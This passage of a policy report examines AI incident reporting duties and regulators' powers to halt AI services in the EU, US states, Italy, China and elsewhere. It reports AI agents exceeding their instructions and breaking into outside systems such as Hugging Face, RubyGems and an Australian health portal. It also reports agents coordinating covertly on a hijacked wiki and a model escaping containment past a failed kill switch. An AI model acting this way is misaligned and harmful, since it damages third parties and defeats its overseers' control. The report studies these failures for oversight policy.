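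OpenAI is also setting clearer rules on when to escalate a warning, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. It is building a system to end tests if the staff it pages do not answer, and eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. Automation would remove the slowest human steps. Extra false alarms seem acceptable in internal research, where a mistaken stop wastes some computing time and delays an experiment.

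Earlier warnings should help too. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. It did not monitor the July tests this way. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after the fact, using monitors it had improved with the investigation's findings. The system also depends on models continuing to write down what they intend, and they may stop doing so.

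The company went beyond the models involved and paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

Weeks later, on 20 September, an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Within a week, OpenAI paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months. It had also just disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions while searching US government websites, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have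 to pause again.

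## Would authorities learn of a failure in time to act?

An authority can order a company to stop a failing system only if it knows about the failure, and often only the developer knows. The European Union, California and New York have therefore passed laws that require developers to report serious failures. As of December 2026, two of the four main reporting duties clearly apply, but neither clearly covers an AI agent that breaks into somebody else's computers. OpenAI's agents did this more than once in 2026. OpenAI took 83 days to notify Australia's government of one break-in and did not report another to the EU.

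### The four reporting duties

| Duty | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | A serious incident that the system caused or probably caused | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest categories | The market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | Probably no practical effect before December 2027 |
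| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, law enforcement | Yes |
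| RAISE Act (New York) | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident, or facts that make one reasonable to believe | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | From 1 January 2027 |

The status of Article 73 is the least certain. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave its start date as August 2026. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems, and Article 73 covers only those systems, so developers probably have little to report under it yet. Once it takes effect, the reporting period will start when a company knows of an incident and sees at least a reasonable likelihood that its system was the cause. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025)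 notes that the first report may be incomplete. The company must then investigate and correct the fault, and according to the practical guide *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, it must avoid altering evidence in ways that would hamper a later evaluation. A company can switch a system off without destroying evidence, but patching it or wiping its servers might destroy some, so the company must save copies before doing either.

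Article 55(1)(c) has applied since August 2025 and sets no deadline in days, but the Code of Practice does. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines for signatories: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The first report must describe the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, what the company is doing about it and anything the company recommends that the AI Office do. The root cause analysis can come later. The company must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after it resolves the incident.

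New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, the 72 hours can start before the company has concluded that an incident occurred, because knowing facts that support a reasonable belief that one did is enough. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), reports that the state aligned some of its key definitions with California's. The shorter deadline won't help with incidents that those definitions leave out.

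### A definition written for systems

Both EU duties depend on the term "serious incident". The Act defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has broadly criticized the definition because many of its terms are vague or undefined.

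Vague terms are common in safety law, and guidance can usually clarify them. A harder problem is that the definition covers only AI systems, not the models they use. In the Act, a model is essentially a set of weights, and a system is a particular set-up that uses a model. The EU first drafted the law for systems with a specific purpose, then added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that legislators did not adapt the definition when they added those rules, although the duty to report model incidents relies on it.

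The institute tests the definition on the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. The breach killed nobody, and Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure under EU law. No public information suggests a sufficiently serious violation of fundamental rights. The remaining criterion is harm to property, which in the rules on systems appears to mean physical objects. The agents stole secrets and took over servers but did no physical damage, so on a literal reading OpenAI had no duty to report.

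The Commission has tried to close this gap by interpretation. Its guidelines on general-purpose models treat a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident. Their examples are cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration of model parameters", in which a person or the model itself copies the weights out of a secure environment. The institute infers from the word "self" that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The word is weak evidence for this, because a model that copies its own weights breaches its own developer's security, which is different from attacking another company. The Code supports the institute's reading better, because signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach if their model's involvement led to it, directly or indirectly.

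Neither document binds a company or a court, because the guidelines set out the Commission's interpretation of the law and the Code is voluntary. The Commission's interpretation still matters a great deal, since no other body enforces these rules. The institute also thinks it is correct, because EU courts consider a provision's purpose and context as well as its wording, and the purpose of this provision is to inform regulators about systemic risks. A company facing a fine could respond that the legislature never wrote that meaning into the law. Until a court decides, cautious companies will report, but others will have a credible argument for not reporting.

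Unreleased models are a further gap, because the Act applies to models placed on the EU market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 9 July, two days before the agents broke in. The institute argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act, and that the report then had to cover every model with a significant role. If so, the duty to report an attack by some 700 agents depended on the few dozen that ran on Sol. A company that had the same accident with internal models alone might not have to report it to the AI Office.

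Some writers read the Act more broadly, arguing that its duties begin when a company starts developing a model for sale in the EU, although regulators cannot enforce them until the launch. Even this reading would not cover a model that the company never intends to sell. The institute suggests extending the duty to internal models whenever an incident has a substantial and foreseeable impact in the EU, but doubts that the current text supports this.

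### How the rules worked in four incidents

All four of these incidents involved OpenAI's agents, so they show how one company behaved under the rules and say little about the others.

| Incident | When it happened | How OpenAI's role came out | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | Spring 2026, for two months | Outside researchers, September | Yes, on an undisclosed date |
| RubyGems | May 2026 | Outside researchers, September | No |
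| Australian health portal | 19 June 2026 | OpenAI's own review, August | OpenAI has not said |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | OpenAI's investigation, July | Yes |

RubyGems is the registry for publishing and downloading Ruby packages. On 12 May its security team announced a major attack involving hundreds of packages. *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the registry suspended new accounts. Four months later three researchers, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, published evidence that OpenAI's agents were behind the attack. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) reviews that evidence. Many packages had "oai" in their names or author details, the code looked machine-written, and the packages fetched files with the same tricks as agents that OpenAI had already admitted were its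 own. Willison finds the shared tricks the most convincing evidence.

Many of the packages were apparently collecting public documents from UK government websites for a research task. Some also tried to steal users' credentials through a flaw that RubyGems fixed more than two months later, and it is unclear whether they succeeded. The researchers say OpenAI had not told RubyGems that it was responsible. Willison thinks OpenAI either could not find the attack in its own records or found it and kept quiet. A stricter reporting duty would help only if OpenAI had found the attack. Otherwise, the company would need better logs and a reason to search them.

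OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German wiki for two months and passed messages to one another in roughly 18,000 posts. After outside researchers exposed this, OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, called it a case of misalignment and promised a framework for disclosing such events. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. A Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when, so outsiders cannot judge whether it met the "without undue delay" standard. TNW points out that nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines obviously applies. Yet a regulator would want to know about agents coordinating in secret for two months, as an early warning.

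OpenAI reported an incident that caused no obvious harm to anyone, but did not report the RubyGems attack, in which a public registry had to stop accepting new users. Severity does not explain the difference. Publicity may partly explain it, though OpenAI's part in the RubyGems attack also became public in September.

The Australian breach exposes a different gap, because none of the four reporting duties requires a report to an Australian body. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and took both public and non-public files. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) calls it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI could have complied with all four duties and left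 Australia uninformed unless a European or American authority passed the report on.

### When a punctual report would arrive

If each of these laws had been in force in July and had covered the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI would have had to report it in New York by 23 July, to the AI Office by 25 July and in California by 4 August. These dates assume that the deadlines ran from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion. Hugging Face had locked out the last agents on 13 July, and OpenAI shut down the last checkpoint it knew of on 29 July. California could therefore have received a report on time but after all the known checkpoints had been shut down.

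Shorter reporting deadlines would have changed little, because most of the delay came before OpenAI knew what had happened. A report is more useful as a warning about the next incident than as a way to stop the current one. The RubyGems attack came 38 days before the Australian breach and 60 days before the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator who knew in May that OpenAI's agents were attacking websites during research tasks could have asked how the company contained them, and might have pressed it to pause. For the regulator to know, though, someone at OpenAI would first have had to recognise the attack.

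### What California may change

The Institute for Law & AI finds three defects in the reporting rules of SB 53, the only US law of this kind in force.

The thresholds for reporting are too high or too uncertain. Theft of model weights and loss of control count as critical safety incidents only if they cause death or bodily injury, so a company would often not have to report that a foreign state had stolen a frontier model's weights. A third category requires 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which a developer can rarely judge with confidence.

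The reports also contain too little. A company must give the incident's date, explain why the law covers it, describe it in "short and plain" terms and note any link to internal use. It does not have to correct or update the report, and SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand a technical investigation. The largest developers must also send quarterly summaries of how they assess the risks of internal use. The summaries cover only the assessments a company decides to make, so a company that assesses its risks less thoroughly has less to disclose.

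Finally, the state can do little with what it learns. It may share reports with the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not with other developers whose models may have the same fault. The public receives only aggregated information from the reports, once a year.

On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom responded to the summer's incidents with *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend legal changes, including a definition of "critical safety incident" that covers a range of loss-of-control incidents. It also asked for advice on a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an independent body regularly checking that it works. The order does not itself change anyone's reporting duties.

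The recommendations, released on 18 November, call for wider incident reporting, verified protocols for shutting models down and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). All of this needs legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

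The Institute for Law & AI has published more detailed amendments:

- Companies would report certain events whether or not they cause harm, among them a cyberattack by a model acting on its own, a model getting around its developer's controls, and theft of unreleased weights.
- They would have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting such events.
- The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general models, including those still in training. SB 53 covers only models above its computing threshold, and public data does not show whether the main model in the Hugging Face breach exceeded it.
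- The Office of Emergency Services could add new categories by regulation, demand records and testimony, examine the systems involved and send confidential alerts to other developers.

The first change matters most, because a company can usually tell whether its model attacked somebody, while engineers and lawyers can argue for weeks over whether there was a "material increase in catastrophic risk". The new definition would clearly cover the attacks on RubyGems, Hugging Face and the Australian portal, and probably the wiki too. The detection duty matters almost as much, because without it a wider definition gives companies one more reason not to look for incidents.

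*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, warns that a premature response can entrench ineffective policies in a fast-changing field. Another reason to move slowly is that SB 53 is partly meant to collect the evidence that later laws will need. But the report also says that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and SB 53 misses the clearest examples from 2026, so it is not collecting much of that evidence.

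### Protecting those who report, and the cost of too many reports

Companies are less likely to report a failure if the report will be used as evidence against them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. They found that few systems both help an industry learn from accidents and hold companies responsible for them, because the two goals require opposite designs. Fear of fines can ruin a voluntary system meant for learning, so they suggest separate channels. The Federal Aviation Administration alone runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

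In the EU, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it doesn't protect a company from penalties for what the report reveals. The Institute for Law & AI raises the possibility of a safe harbour like the one in aviation, which shields the reporter from sanctions. It also proposes a milder version, in which the Commission would treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith. The milder version seems better for AI, because a full safe harbour would let a reckless company escape sanctions by reporting promptly, and there are few enough frontier developers for the AI Office to pursue one that doesn't report.

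Employees need protection because they may know about a failure that their managers prefer not to report. *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) calls such protections a light-touch way to give government access to vital information about risks. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to CalMatters (2025). That could leave out an engineer who happens to notice something like the message board that OpenAI's agents were using in May.

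Wider duties and better protection will both produce more reports for authorities to read. OpenAI searched billions of training and evaluation runs for past incidents. If agents got around a control in one run in a million, every billion runs would yield 1,000 reportable events, most of them trivial, and an office receiving that many trivial reports may well miss a serious one. Writing reports also takes up engineers' time while they are trying to contain the problem. The reports may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet, which makes a large collection of them attractive to hackers.

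These burdens are a reason to sort reports by urgency. The Code already allows companies to group similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest. Rules could require a call within a day of an attack on an outside party, but only a quarterly summary of near misses inside a laboratory. SB 53 also addresses duplicate reporting. Under the text reproduced by CounselStack, California can designate federal reporting rules at least as strict as its own.

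### Are authorities ready to act on a report?

The Australian case is the best-documented example of a government's response, because the minister responsible released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
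| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach |
| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails an address at Services Australia meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 14:12 | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 14 September | After the weekend, staff begin to verify the flaw |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the flaw exists |
| 19 September | By now the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity bodies and Australia's AI Safety Institute have heard |

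OpenAI accounts for 83 of those 92 days, and its security team already knew for at least 29 of them. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken too long, as ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports. The flaw was still there when the agency tested for it in September, so for almost three months anyone else who found it could have used it.

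The nine days in Canberra are more worrying for an emergency in which an AI system is still running. Services Australia has a security centre that works around the clock, but OpenAI's message went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. The email described a security vulnerability, so it may have looked like a routine bug report. OpenAI could have telephoned, and the government could have told AI companies whom to call. Officials also spent time worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to. Australia has since set up a taskforce, conducted a rapid review and begun planning AI safety legislation for 2027.

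Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a California portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. New York's new office must also accept reports from the public, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Public reports are useful because victims often notice an incident first. RubyGems knew on 12 May that it was under attack, and Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion three days before OpenAI's decisive alert. Neither knew who the attacker was, but an authority with their evidence and the power to demand OpenAI's logs might have identified the attacker within days.

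Wei and Heim find a similar benefit in aviation, where one study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the regulator. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff supplied 7% of the total.

Besides a portal, authorities need staff who can judge at any hour whether a report justifies a shutdown. National planning has also tended to treat AI incidents as a branch of cybersecurity. The White House's AI Action Plan of 2025 recommended building federal capacity to respond to AI incidents, but Wei and Heim read this as mostly about security incidents, such as an outsider compromising a model, and less about harm that the model itself causes. A government team trained mainly for security incidents might repeat OpenAI's mistake of early July and fix the server while leaving the model running.

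Drills could expose much of this cheaply. An agency could send a realistic report to its own published address on a Friday night and time how long it takes to reach somebody with the authority to act. In Canberra, an emailed report took nine days to reach such a person, even though it identified the sender, described the flaw and offered help.

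## What can authorities outside the United States order?

The European Union and China can order a company to take an AI service off their markets. Britain has no law written for this purpose, though several older laws might allow it. The fastest orders so far have come from data protection authorities. Italy's authority acted against one chatbot within two days of first asking questions about it. The EU has had powers over the largest models since 2 August 2026, but by early December it had publicly used them only to ask for information.

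In the EU, which authority can act depends on whether the target is an AI system or the model inside it. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, national market surveillance authorities supervise most systems, and the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

### Orders against AI systems

Suppose the software firm's CV-screening tool starts rejecting every applicant over 50. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, a national authority with good reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must investigate. The procedure then runs as follows:

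1. The authority evaluates whether the tool complies with the Act.
2. If it does not, the authority requires the firm to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of at most 15 working days.
3. If the firm does too little in that time, the authority takes provisional measures. It can restrict or ban the tool on its national market, withdraw it or recall it.
4. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must restrict the tool on their own markets. For a practice that the Act prohibits outright, the period is 30 days.
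5. If somebody objects, Article 81 gives the Commission six months from the notification to decide, or 60 days for a prohibited practice.

Here a provisional measure comes after the evaluation and after the firm has missed its deadline, whereas in many fields it stops the danger while officials investigate. The deadline can be at most 15 working days, so an authority in a hurry could allow the firm a single day. The EU's general rules on product surveillance also entitle the firm to at least ten working days to state its case, but an authority may skip this when the matter is urgent.

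Authorities can enforce little of the EU AI Act for now. An order under Article 79 depends on a breach of the Act, and the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, an authority would mostly have to rely on the prohibitions and the transparency rules. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. This power is useful for unforeseen failures, but authorities probably cannot use it before the same date.

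The national authority may also lack jurisdiction over the system. Since July 2026, Article 75 has given the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and for systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. The CV tool stays with the national authority because the software firm built it on somebody else's model. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's models, so a national authority worried about it has to send the AI Office a reasoned request. The office then has up to four months to say whether it will act.

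Article 75a gives the office the powers of a national authority over these systems, including the power to order their withdrawal or recall. The office can also inspect and seal business premises, but only in the EU, and most of the largest developers keep their research staff and many of their servers elsewhere.

### Requests to the developers of models

For general-purpose models, the Act provides three powers of increasing severity.

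Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer. The Commission decides how long the developer has to answer.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It may do so when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the Commission ask for the model weights and the servers that host them, request the same access as the developer's own employees, and have the developer turn off logging so that it cannot watch the tests.

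Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer comply with certain duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A request to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern", but a request to withdraw the model need only be necessary and appropriate. On a literal reading, the Commission could request a withdrawal without evaluating the model first, although a court might find it odd that the harsher measure needs less evidence.

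Before using any of these powers, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, but this is optional and need not delay an emergency request. If, during a dialogue about measures, the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This could be the quickest way to get a partial restriction from a cooperative company.

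A Commission request under Article 93 works much like an order, because a developer that ignores it, intentionally or through negligence, can be fined under Article 101. But a fine is the only sanction Article 101 provides. Nothing in Articles 91 to 93 lets the Commission switch off a server or tell internet providers to block a model, and a developer willing to pay the fine could keep its model running while it argued its case.

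The current text of Article 101 of the EU AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for all the failures it lists, including a refusal to withdraw a model. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the cap is €300 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives the same ceiling but adds a lower one of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, which is not in the current text.

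In an emergency, the sanctions for systems may put more pressure on a company than those for models. Under Article 75c, the AI Office can add a penalty of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day it disobeys. The same developer would start paying about €1.4 million a day at once, though the total would take 219 days to match the maximum fine. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties but sets no rate. If a dangerous model reaches the public mainly through its developer's own chatbot, the AI Office might therefore do better to order the chatbot off the market than to request the model's withdrawal.

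### How fast could an EU order come?

| Step | Time limit in the text |
|---|---|
| National authority evaluates a system | None |
| Company corrects, withdraws or recalls it | At most 15 working days |
| National authority imposes provisional measures | None |
| Other countries or the Commission object | 3 months, or 30 days for a prohibited practice |
| Developer answers an information request | The Commission decides case by case |
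| AI Office evaluates a model | None |
| Commission requests a withdrawal | None |
| Developer answers preliminary findings before a fine | At least 21 days |
| Commission orders interim measures on a model | None |

The interim measures in the last row are the EU's closest equivalent to an emergency stop for models. They come from Article 5(3) of the European Commission's procedural regulation, which took effect on 10 August 2026. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings and can keep a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

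If the developer has already admitted the main facts, the Commission might manage this in one to two weeks, assuming several days to assemble the evidence and several more to draft and adopt a decision. The closest precedent comes from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which gives the Commission a similar power. On 17 April 2024 the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment for a scheme that paid users to watch videos. On 22 April it announced that it intended to suspend the scheme, and on 24 April TikTok suspended it voluntarily. The Commission has been much slower in competition law, taking almost four months to order interim measures against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

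The TikTok case has become more relevant to AI because the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Act covers how ChatGPT works as a service, but not how OpenAI trains the underlying model.

Without interim measures, an order would probably take months, because the Commission would ask for documents, wait for answers and evaluate the model before making its request. A national authority could act faster against an AI system. If it evaluated the CV tool in a week and gave the firm two days to respond, it could impose a national ban within about ten days, but other countries would have three months to object before the ban counted as justified.

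The Commission's power to order interim measures is untested in court and has weaknesses. It appears in a procedural regulation that the Commission wrote, not in the Act, so a developer could argue that the Commission gave itself more power than the legislature gave it. Article 101 doesn't list disobeying an interim measure as grounds for a fine, although the Commission could still fine the developer for the underlying infringement. The power also requires an infringement, so an unreleased model like the main one in the Hugging Face breach might again fall outside the rules.

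### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office prefers to begin informally. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases in which these are not sufficient. It has kept to that order:

- On 24 August it sent its first formal information requests to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date.
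- By 9 October it had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by their models, as reported in dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). It had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).
- In November a Commission spokesperson described the questions, which Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises. They cover how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies have changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.
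- On 6 December it was still assessing the replies, and formal proceedings could open the same month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats these requests as the first test of the rules. The Commission had announced no evaluation under Article 92, withdrawal request or fine by then, 126 days after its powers began. Nobody needed an emergency order in that time, since OpenAI had shut down the models from the July breach before August. The slow pace is therefore weak evidence of how the office would act while a model was still doing damage, but it does show that the normal route is an inquiry into past events. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups urge the EU to go further, up to market removal if necessary,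 and to check developers' claims itself.

Staffing is a more obvious obstacle. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the office's evaluation unit at 36 people in late July. Three days later, McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the office was adding 38 people. Uuk says the New York Times counted only about 40 in the office's AI safety unit two months after that. These figures may describe different or overlapping groups, so adding them would be unwise. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

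In an emergency, a unit of 40 specialists could keep only about eight on duty at any time, even if the whole unit worked shifts and did nothing else. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness.

National authorities are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point was, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). According to the same article, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post.

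The office now has channels for receiving alerts from others. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes an anonymous channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on somebody else's model. The travel agency with the runaway booking assistant could use the second, but it would have to give its name, and the developer it depends on might later see the file. The agency would also have to email a signed form, which makes the channel poorly suited to an emergency at night.

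### Data protection orders

Data protection authorities have already stopped AI services. Article 58(2)(f) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets them temporarily or permanently limit or ban the processing of personal data. A public chatbot can hardly operate without processing its users' messages and identities, so a ban on processing usually amounts to a ban on the service.

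Italy's authority, the Garante, used this power against ChatGPT in 2023. On 20 March a bug exposed some users' chat titles and payment details to other users. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI cut off Italian users the day after the order.

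The block applied to ChatGPT but not to the model behind it, so Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI technology, stayed available in Italy. People could also still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. On 11 April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI added privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April after four weeks.

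The Garante moved faster against the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. On 28 January it asked what personal data DeepSeek's chatbot collected and where the company stored it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante considered this answer completely inadequate and ordered an immediate limitation on 30 January.

The order against DeepSeek achieved less than the one against ChatGPT. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but the website apparently remained in use, since Italy's competition authority opened a case in June 2025 over the chatbot's warnings to users. Anyone who had downloaded DeepSeek's open weights could also keep running them. There is no clear public record of a settlement like the one that brought ChatGPT back. OpenAI had a reason to negotiate because it wanted to keep its Italian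 customers, but a company that denies the authority's jurisdiction can ignore it until app stores remove its app or internet providers block its website.

DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea's privacy regulator, which recommended a narrower measure. The company suspended new downloads there on 15 February 2025 and resumed them on 28 April after changing its privacy practices. People who already had the app could use it throughout.

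Italy would now find it harder to repeat its 2023 order against OpenAI. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, so any national data protection authority could act. Since February 2024, an Irish subsidiary has been responsible for European users' data, which makes Ireland's authority OpenAI's lead regulator. A rapid stop therefore depends more on that authority. Other national authorities can still adopt urgent measures under Article 66 of the GDPR, but only for their own territory and for up to three months.

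These orders also require a breach of data protection law, which was easy to allege against a chatbot trained on web pages full of personal details. A privacy regulator might have no obvious grounds to intervene against an agent attacking a power grid, and an order to stop processing Italians' data would not oblige the developer to stop the agent.

### National blocks in 2026

In January 2026, governments in South-East Asia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January, and the Philippines followed within days. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after xAI promised further safeguards. Indonesia restored access conditionally on 1 February.

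A government can impose this kind of block without the developer's consent by instructing local internet providers, and it can take effect within hours of a decision. But it only keeps people in that country from reaching the service, and many of them can get around it with a VPN. It does not stop an agent from attacking the country's computers from servers abroad under changing addresses. The block may be most useful as leverage, and in the Grok case the company did change its product within weeks.

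### What China can suspend

China's rules give its authorities broad discretion over AI services offered to the public. The main text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023.

Article 14 requires a service provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it, correct the fault (for instance, by training the model further), and report to the authorities. If someone uses the service for illegal activities, the provider must warn them, restrict functions, or suspend or end their access.

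Article 21 applies where other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data, prescribe no penalty. It lets the authorities warn a company and order it to correct the problem by a set deadline. If the company refuses, or if the circumstances are serious, they can order it to suspend the service. The article does not define "serious", so officials could skip the correction period for a grave failure. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, have other bodies take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking the service.

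An older set of rules, the 2022 provisions on "deep synthesis", requires even less of the authorities, who do not have to prove a violation before acting. The provisions cover technology that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. If the authorities find that such a service carries a relatively large information security risk, they can require the company to suspend new registrations, updates or other services while it removes the danger. They can also require this of companies that supply the underlying technology, such as the developer of the model an app is built on.

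Chinese authorities use their powers, at least against small services. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration announced that a campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 apps, agents and other products in its first phase. Most of these cases seem to have involved unregistered services, fake images and similar abuses, so they are weak evidence of how China would handle a frontier model that resisted control.

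The Interim Measures have a gap much like the EU's, because they do not cover organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Chinese authorities would have to use other laws to stop a laboratory that lost control of an internal model. Under the Cybersecurity Law, the government can take the drastic step of restricting network communications in a particular area to deal with a major security emergency, if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves.

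### What British law already allows

Britain has no statute that lets a minister or regulator order a developer to shut down a model. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models with the cooperation of their developers but cannot compel them to do anything. In an emergency, the government would have to find an applicable law written for another purpose.

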